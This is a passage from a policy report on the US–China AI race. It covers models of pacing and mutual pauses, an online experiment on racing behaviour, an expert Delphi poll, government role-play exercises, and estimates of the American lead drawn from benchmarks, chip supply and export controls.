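| 5% of compute to capability research, 25% to safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 25% to safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| 2.5% to capability research, safety unchanged | 57% | 24% | 33% | 83% |
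| Research may use only older models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

The last two rules make the leader's own laboratories safer. With no foreign rival, the ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the rule on older models lowers it to 68%. But both rules slow development mainly towards the end, when models are most capable. The leader then spends months near the top of the scale while the follower catches up, so two countries are running very dangerous models, one of them with much less safety knowledge. Limits on the research share spread the delay across the whole takeoff, and most of these limits do better.

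This result conflicts with the advice of the AI Futures Project, which prefers to slow down late, when the danger is greatest and capable models can help with safety research. That is sensible for a country without a rival, but judging by Gan's figures, it seems a poor plan when a rival is racing. The group accepts that spending more time at lower capability might be better if developers cannot prevent theft and distillation.

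Anthropic has now adopted a mild version of a rule restricting research to older models. Its November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), says the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop stronger ones. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

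In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models lie ahead. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, well within an eight-month lead. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is longer than the lead, but the real delay would be shorter because researchers could continue their work with the previous model during each wait.

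The low figures in the table's second column depend on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere, perhaps through a defensive intervention. Without that assumption, a 12-month American pause lowers global risk only from 99% to 94%. The risk is also 94% if both countries race but the follower adopts half of the leader's safety advances. Combining the pause with this adoption of safety advances lowers the risk to 47%. Slowing down gives the leader time to learn about safety, but the rival's models become safer only if that knowledge reaches the people who build them.

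### A disaster that both countries share

In Gan's simulations, the follower races whatever the leader does. Fudenberg and Koh let both sides choose their speed, and they think their results for firms might also apply to the United States and China. A disaster would hurt both sides, so the follower has its own reason to stop at the capability level that safety knowledge can handle.

In the pacing equilibrium, the side that is behind races until it catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. Two companies might accept a tie, but a government that values the lead itself would be giving it up. If capability is already too far above the safe level, the leader doesn't wait for the other side to catch up.

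States may also be fiercer rivals than firms. In the model, this brings β, the loss from the other side's progress, closer to α, the gain from one's own. As β approaches α, the gains and losses nearly cancel out when both sides advance, so the lower hazard cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), falls towards zero. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, does not change. Hostile states could therefore sustain mutual restraint at lower levels of danger than firms could, but they could still race because each expects the other to.

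That expectation is reasonable if the state's programme is hidden. A company reveals a model when it releases it, but a state could keep a military model secret until foreign intelligence notices it. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest detection lag at which pacing can be sustained. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.6, the limit is 0.09 units of time. It rises to 0.61 at a hazard of 0.9, and above a hazard of 1 pacing can be sustained at any lag.

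Shared danger can make up for poor monitoring, but only if both governments recognise the danger. Chinese leaders would have little reason to hold back if they thought it was small or expected it to affect only American laboratories.

### The clock on a mutual pause

If both countries pause capability research and continue safety research, neither loses ground. In Gan's main case, a 12-month mutual pause leaves a global risk of 27%, only slightly below the 29% from an American pause alone. But a mutual pause can last longer than 12 months, while a longer American pause would let the follower overtake. A 24-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 7% and a 36-month pause 2.3%, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger.

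Each country still has a reason to cheat. In Gan's game, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to a country, a secret advance that the other side fails to answer is worth 3.2, an open race is worth 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.6. Inspectors detect cheating at a rate of m findings a month, and this monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 times m. If a country is caught while the other side can still respond, the result is an open race. When the other side has w months to respond, the probability of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw).

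Deterrence requires m to be at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w, where 2.2 is the gain from cheating successfully and 1.5 is the gain from cooperating, both compared with racing. Each country will also reject monitoring whose burden exceeds its 1.5 gain from cooperating, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. Both conditions hold only if w is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

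The window shrinks during the pause even though the capability gap between the two countries does not narrow. Both countries keep installing chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and needs less time to catch the paused leader.

| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Value of cooperating after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
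| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below the critical window at month 18.9. From then on, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth, and both countries would prefer the open race. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its research after catching the other country cheating, the agreement stops being workable earlier, at month 10.9. If both countries commit to matching each other's safety research, it remains workable until month 25.5.

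Deterrence gives only weak protection in this game. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that cheats has a 32% chance of being caught in time and losing the benefits of cooperation. That risk is enough to cancel the gain from cheating, but a government that miscalculated or liked to gamble would probably succeed, because it would have a 68% chance of escaping detection in time.

The month 18.9 result also depends on assumed values. Gan says there is no evidence to guide estimates of how much countries value survival and control. The game uses a 40% chance of catastrophe in an open race. With the takeoff model's 80%, a leader that caught a rival cheating would at first prefer to keep waiting, so its threat to restart would not be credible until month 6.1. Cooperation would last only until month 10.4. The finding that the window shrinks is far more robust, because it follows from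 the growth of compute.

Being overtaken during the pause may not be decisive. In Gan's main case, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still completes the takeoff first. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it while it lasts, for instance in a cyberattack or a war. Bauschard's question about what a lead allows one side to do to the other therefore applies to agreements as well.

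### When slowing down costs nothing abroad

A slowdown in the United States would preserve its lead if China slowed equally, but that would require Chinese progress to depend almost entirely on new American work. The United States could also keep its lead if its laboratories were fast enough to slow down and still match China's pace. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that they are. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China overall, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. At equal capability, the American laboratory would do research about 1.9 times as fast.

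By that estimate, a leading American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's research with less than 30% of its own compute and use the rest for customers, safety and security. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that companies make a similar shift if automated research crosses a threshold of severe risk, moving resources from that research into wider use of existing AI or into making the research safer.

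Parrack's calculation leaves out part of what an American laboratory would lose by slowing down. A Chinese laboratory advances through its own research and through what it learns from American models. If an American laboratory matched only the progress that comes from the Chinese laboratory's own research, it would avoid being overtaken but would gradually lose its lead, as in Gan's model. Parrack accepts rough parity as a fallback, because with nine times the compute the American side could still run nine times as many AI workers. That argument depends on the number of workers deciding the contest, and it is weak if a single more capable model could defeat many weaker ones.

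A rule that slows AI development may cause less delay than its text implies, because slower work might prevent some setbacks. Parrack raises this possibility, noting that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026.

The same slowdown gives up more of the lead if the follower has plenty of compute. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader would erase a six-month lead in 4.4 months. Chip controls are meant to keep the follower from getting that compute. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the objection about China partly by supporting three chip-control bills. Gan finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the 12-month catch-up time, while halving diffusion adds 2.9. Better security at American laboratories could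 therefore gain more time than chip controls. Parrack warns that the laboratories are not on course to withstand theft by a state, and a rival that stole the best model's weights could erase most of the lead at once, whether or not the Americans had slowed down.

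## Experiments and expert judgement on racing

The models assume that firms and governments work out their best response to a rival. An online experiment published in July 2026 is the most direct attempt so far to see how people actually behave in an AI race.

### A race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, but if only one player chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race took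 nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a "setback", which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 90% group, for example, choosing Unsafe in a third of the rounds meant a 30% risk. Losers kept their small earnings, and one player's setback did not reduce the other's earnings.

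The table applies these rules to a nine-round race and gives a player's average earnings in points.

| Behaviour | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Player Unsafe once, rival always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player always Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Playing Unsafe for a single round against a Safe rival breaks the tie and wins the whole prize, so it is profitable even when the maximum risk is 90%. In the 60% and 90% groups, two players who are always Unsafe end up much poorer than two Safe players. In the 10% group they end up slightly richer, so players in that group hardly faced a dilemma.

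The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and analysed the choices of 338. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time on average in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers found no difference between 60% and 90%, although they had predicted before collecting data that players would be more careful at 90%. A player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, did not affect play either, though they had predicted it would.

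The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people played in the first two. The eight-point difference is significant in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for players' backgrounds and for the links between choices within a pair. The groups also played at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that higher risk made players more careful.

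### The effect of falling behind

The paper's title comes from an exploratory regression that the researchers ran after their predictions failed. It related each choice to what had happened in the race so far, and the rival's last move was the strongest predictor. In the fullest version of the regression, a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time chooses it about 65% of the time after the rival has chosen Unsafe.

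Falling behind has a smaller estimated effect. A player falls one full step behind by choosing Safe for two rounds while the other player chooses Unsafe. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raises the same player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 57%. After a player's own choice of Unsafe, however, players who are ahead appear slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Position has no significant effect in a regression where its effect is held constant across all situations.

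Even the 57% estimate is uncertain. If position had no effect, the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero (the p-value) would be 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value rises to 0.113 if the regression leaves out players' first-round choices. The title therefore claims more than the data support.

The finding about rivals is firmer, with a p-value of 0.002. But the estimate falls by more than half, and its p-value rises to 0.057, in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. Some of what looks like copying may come from pairs that were reckless from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as cause and effect.

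They also simulated a population in which each member follows one of four fixed strategies and tends to adopt whichever earns more. At a maximum risk of 90%, the most successful strategy is to begin Safe and then copy the rival. At 60%, it is better to begin Unsafe and then copy. But the simulation matches the real players best when earnings have very little influence on which strategy members adopt. The real players in the 90% group still chose Unsafe more than half the time, so they had not settled on the cautious strategy.

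### What the experiment implies for a narrower gap

Slowing only American firms narrows their lead over China, and slowing only the leading company narrows the gap between firms. If falling behind makes developers reckless, a narrower gap should make the follower more careful, and the same estimate implies that it would make the leader more reckless by about as much, so total corner-cutting would hardly change. Narrowing the gap would reduce danger mainly where the follower's mistakes are more dangerous than the leader's, as in Gan's model, where the follower knows less about safety.

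The response to rivals' choices matters more for policy. If companies respond the same way, a common rule that stops one firm from cutting corners also gives the others less reason to do so. The same reasoning supports the objection about rival nations, because a Chinese developer outside the rule could still give American firms a reason to evade it or lobby against it.

However, the experiment cannot show that competition causes unsafe development. Every player had a rival and raced for the same prize, so there was no comparison group without competitive pressure. The experiment also does not test disclosure, because every player could see their rival's last choice, accumulated risk and progress.

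The setback resembles a crude form of liability, since it takes money from winners in proportion to the corners they cut. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not make players more cautious. But players could lose only what they had earned in the race, much as a bankrupt company cannot pay more than it owns, and the experiment did not include harm to outsiders. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest liability, transparency, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns as subjects for future experiments.

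The players were 28 years old on average and spent about 20 minutes on the study. Company boards might be more careful than the players, because they have months to decide, lawyers to advise them and reputations to protect, or less careful, because they spend other people's money and face investors who want growth. Players read in the instructions that they were competing for "technological supremacy", which may have encouraged some to race. The results apply even less directly to governments, which may fear military defeat and often cannot see what a rival is doing.

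*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested seven AI models as players in a similar race, with two to five players in each. It found that a model could recall the rules well but still be poor at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving models the correct arithmetic could change their later choices. Simulated players are a poor substitute for the executives who make these decisions in real companies.

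### A poll of 272 specialists

A Delphi study polls experts anonymously over several rounds, showing them each other's answers and reasons so they can revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three. The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity of only those within their own expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

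One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. Experts gave it a 16.6% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as before (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). They also gave estimates for a scenario in which both make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

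| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, current practices | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics has the largest proportional fall in the table, at more than half. The experts apparently thought racing was easier to reduce than the other three risks. But Saeri and colleagues did not define the pragmatic efforts, so one expert may have imagined a licensing law and another a voluntary code. The question also combined races between companies with races between countries. An expert could have given a low second figure because domestic rules would restrain companies, without expecting those rules to slow the race with China.

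When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%. Competitive dynamics may have ranked higher on severity partly because only people who study them rated their severity. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do, and people worried about AI may be more willing to answer a long survey about its risks.

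The survey did not ask which remedies work, so Saeri and colleagues' recommendations of regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and transparency are their own rather than the panel's. Some experts proposed remedies in their written comments. One suggested that developers form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, through which they could police each other, set minimum standards and share safety research. The same expert said government could help by making it easier for competitors to report and share information about incidents, and thought "a little bit of coordination" would be enough within the industry, but was less certain about the international level.

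### Role-play with officials

Role-play exercises can involve the kinds of people who would make the real decisions. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has built a series of them around crises caused by AGI. Girven, writing for RAND, reports 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which players advise the US president on national security. They learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed the AGI threshold and asks for government support. Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some wanted to give laboratories access to sensitive or classified data.

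The players' views on racing depended on what they feared. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or counter China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected being first to bring a lasting advantage, which is the fourth premise of the rival-nation objection, favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

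These runs show which beliefs lead people towards acceleration, but they provide no evidence about what China would do. RAND wrote the Chinese programme into the scenario, so no American decision could have prevented it. No comparison group faced the same crisis with a safety agreement or a liability law already in place. Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction.

Intelligence Rising is a board game about the AI race. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), a typical game lasts four to five hours and has four teams, which represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The game grew out of earlier role-plays that *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes. The designers of those role-plays wanted to explore whether states would pay for harm caused by their national champions,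 and how players would react if they suspected a rival of secret research. Both questions bear on liability and disclosure, but a game in which players improvise cannot isolate the effect of either.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had funded a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a national asset, so the officials had reasons to hesitate even before any foreign competitor appeared. They also had to rely on the developer for information because they could not assess the model independently. Afterwards they wanted their own technical experts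 and regular reporting from developers, and they saw public funding and procurement as ways to obtain that reporting.

In the second half of the exercise, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the governments lost the leverage they had over FlowGPT's developer. The organisers wrote this into the scenario, so the exercise does not show how likely it is. But it does show a weakness in rules aimed at a single developer, since criminals can switch to a model whose maker the government cannot control.

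## Measurements of the American lead over China

Amodei would limit pacing to the size of the American lead, but experts disagree widely about how large it is. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks. In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, the writer Dan Wang estimated six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Measurements differ almost as much, but the reasons for their differences can be identified.

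### Counting back from a release date

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored as well. The scores come from an index that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

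The lag therefore grows by a day every day and drops when a new model comes out. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights became public. If that happened on 27 July, as Moonshot had planned, and no better open model came out before K3.1 Pro, the lag had reached 195 days by early November. K3.1 Pro then reduced it to 64 days. The same method can give a lag of about two months or more than six, depending on the week of measurement.

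For a slowdown lasting a year or more, the average lag matters more than the smallest lag. If a model is *a* months behind at release and its successor arrives *T* months later, the average lag between the two releases is *a* + *T*/2. For Kimi K3, this is 145 days, or nearly five months.

Raschka compares open models with proprietary ones, not China with the United States. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, about three months further back than K3.1 Pro. The method would not count a Chinese model with private weights, so it could overstate China's lag. It also dates K3.1 Pro later than its product launch by Moonshot on 24 October, Beijing time, when the model was only 53 days behind.

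Other indices give similar averages. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score and finds that the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can.

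Mozilla also finds that open models double their task length faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months, but this extrapolation is risky because diffusion from the leader slows as the gap narrows.

On another Artificial Analysis index, K3.1 Pro was expected to narrow the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. New American models can reopen such a gap within weeks, and Artificial Analysis changes the tests in that index between versions.

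### Tests that developers have not seen

The Commerce Department's eight-month estimate comes from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US government. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks covering cyberattacks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It scored the models like students taking an exam, modeling the probability that model *i* solves task *j* as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1.

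On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it more than 90% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks implied a lag of only two months. Some of CAISI's results show where the other six came from.

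| Benchmark | Available to developers beforehand? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | Only to a few outsiders | 79% | 63% | 46% |

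Public tests can make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. A developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and the test's questions may end up in the training data. On many public tests, as on MMLU, the best models also score close to full marks. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models trailing by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones.

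CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which guards against the charge that it picked tests favoring American models. But the result still depends on how the subjects are weighted. Each of the five counts equally, so a single cyber benchmark, on which V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, determines a fifth of the result. The eight-month figure is also for the spring, before Moonshot released K3 or K3.1 Pro.

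### The gap in cyber capability

The lead in cyberattacks, Bauschard's example of where a lead matters, should be measured separately. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as American models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the lag for the later GLM-5.3 is close to the top of AISI's range for GLM-5.2.

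Kimi K3 looked much weaker at hacking than at front-end coding, for which it is best known. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models gained full control of the target 20 times on average, while K3 never did. K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it could still threaten poorly defended networks.

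The two institutes gave no figure in months for K3. Such a figure would hide how uneven progress is. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its four-to-seven-month result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. A follower that matched an ordinary improvement in four months could need much longer to match an exceptional one.

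### Models that nobody outside has tested

All these measurements compare publicly available models. As Raschka notes, American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true gap is the public gap plus the time American companies hold a model back, minus the time Chinese companies do. If the public gap is four months, and American companies hold a model back for three months and Chinese companies for one, the true gap is six months.

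American companies probably wait longer than Chinese companies to release their best models. A follower gains customers by releasing quickly, while a leader has time for months of internal deployment and testing. Nobody outside the companies knows how long either group waits, so a government that wants to base policy on the true gap between the two countries would need access to unreleased models at home and intelligence about those in China.

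### Chips and data centres

The American advantage in computing power is far larger than a lead of a few months would suggest. Wang estimates the ratio at about seven to one, and Parrack at nine to one. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examine one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred that four buildings could supply their computers with 286 megawatts. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which processors were inside.

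The Horinger site has about 105,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips in operation and 8,000 of an older type. Together they are equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed in depth are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

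American export controls restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Huawei's 910C chip does about 0.76 times the work of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's current B200 and B300 do about 2.5 times the work of an H100. Huawei also makes fewer chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the two shortfalls and conclude that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

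Chinese firms also have less money to spend on AI than American firms, and lifting the controls would not close that gap. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Chinese companies supplement the computing power Huawei can supply by smuggling in Nvidia chips and renting others abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts foreign cloud capacity available to China at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chinese developers may therefore have more computing power available in foreign data centres than in all 907,000 of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026, which equal about 690,000 H100s.

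Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent this computing power at all (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

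Moonshot's forecast is the most direct evidence of what the rule might do, but it is second-hand and describes the worst case. A company in its position might exaggerate to win relief from Washington or support from Beijing. It might also find substitutes. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 chip controls, Chinese research shifted towards compression and other ways of getting more from limited computing power. Around major American policy events, Chinese developers also made many more copies of open language-model software to work on, while American developers barely changed. These are associations, and copying software is very different from training a frontier model, but they do suggest that controls encourage efficiency gains that later make the controls less effective.

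### Evidence on distillation

Chinese firms can also save research effort through distillation, which Anthropic and OpenAI accuse them of doing on a large scale. If the Chinese firms depend on it, better defences at American companies would slow China without slowing anyone else.

Events in autumn 2026 provided a rough test of whether Chinese companies depend on American models. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, recalls that after Anthropic tightened its defences, Chinese companies went more than two months without a major flagship release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released new models. Many observers took the gap as proof of dependence. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro then came close to the best American models, which 佘 treats as a counterexample. 佘 also reports Moonshot's position that K3's gains came from the company's own changes to the model's architecture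 and training method.

Neither inference is safe. Two months without a new flagship are not unusual for companies that release them a few times a year, and Moonshot could have collected American outputs for K3.1 Pro before the defences improved. A new architecture does not rule out distillation either, because the architecture determines how a model learns from its training data, and some of that data can still come from another model's outputs.

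K3's uneven results may also be a sign that it depends on American models. K3 is strong at coding but trails badly at cyberattacks, and The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so anyone training on their answers would obtain few good examples. A simpler explanation, that Moonshot put less effort into hacking, also fits the results. The evidence makes some dependence plausible but does not show how many months Moonshot gained from it.

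### China's own rules

Before releasing some generative AI services to the public in mainland China, companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. American federal law has no such requirement. The Chinese rule is part of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. It applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general-purpose chatbots. The assessment deals largely with content, including political content.

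The Measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in China, so companies can still train models, deploy them internally and sell them only to foreigners. The rules therefore delay products more than capability research, much as a release limit would in the United States.

The Measures set no deadline for the security assessment. The separate rules on algorithm registration give the regulator 30 working days once it has a complete file. Abiri's example, Baidu's ERNIE Bot, waited six months in 2023, but it is a poor guide to the usual delay because Baidu unveiled the chatbot in March, before the Measures existed, and opened it to the public about two weeks after they took effect. More recently, Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro only 100 days after K3. Companies can prepare one model while regulators review another, so a review could take longer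 than 100 days, but that pace makes a routine wait of half a year for every new version seem unlikely.

China's current rules thus add little to *r*, the rival's delay. Hal Brands argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that if the United States considers pacing, it must also seriously pursue reciprocal restraint from China. China's existing assessment is not a substitute for such restraint, although it shows that Beijing is willing to make its companies wait when it cares about the risk.

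### How many months there are to spend

A reasonable estimate of the American lead in public models in December 2026 is four to eight months. The lower figure is the average on indices that rely mostly on public tests, and the higher is CAISI's result with unseen tests included. Raschka's figure of 93 days is below this range because K3.1 Pro is only a month old, and the lag will keep growing until the next strong Chinese model is released. Unreleased American models probably add to the lead, but a government that could not verify by how much would be unwise to count on the addition when deciding how much to slow down.

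Export controls could add a few months to China's lag. If Moonshot's interval between major releases (*T*) rose from six months to twelve and its lag at launch (*a*) stayed the same, its average lag, *a* + *T*/2, would grow by three months. Adding three months to the estimate of four to eight for China as a whole would make it seven to eleven. Parekh describes a similar change, with a lag of three to six months before the November restrictions and nine months afterward.

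Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls chips the most important ingredient in AI development. In a passage quoted in Cryptonewz's *Anthropic Outlines 3 Measures to Keep US Ahead of China in AI*, the company says that closing off both illicit computing power and distillation might secure an American lead over China of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, and its estimate assumes stricter enforcement than earlier controls achieved.

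These gains would also come gradually, because Chinese developers keep the chips they already have and may now be training the models they will release next spring. A slowdown that began today would have to fit within the current lead of four to eight months, while one that began in 2028 might have a year or more if the controls held.

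## Safety laws that bind every seller in a market

A safety law that delays only American developers uses up some of their four-to-eight-month lead over Chinese competitors. A law that applies to every company selling in a market can delay the Chinese developers too, without a treaty, if they want customers there. The largest law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for the models behind chatbots and AI agents.

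### Who has to comply in Europe

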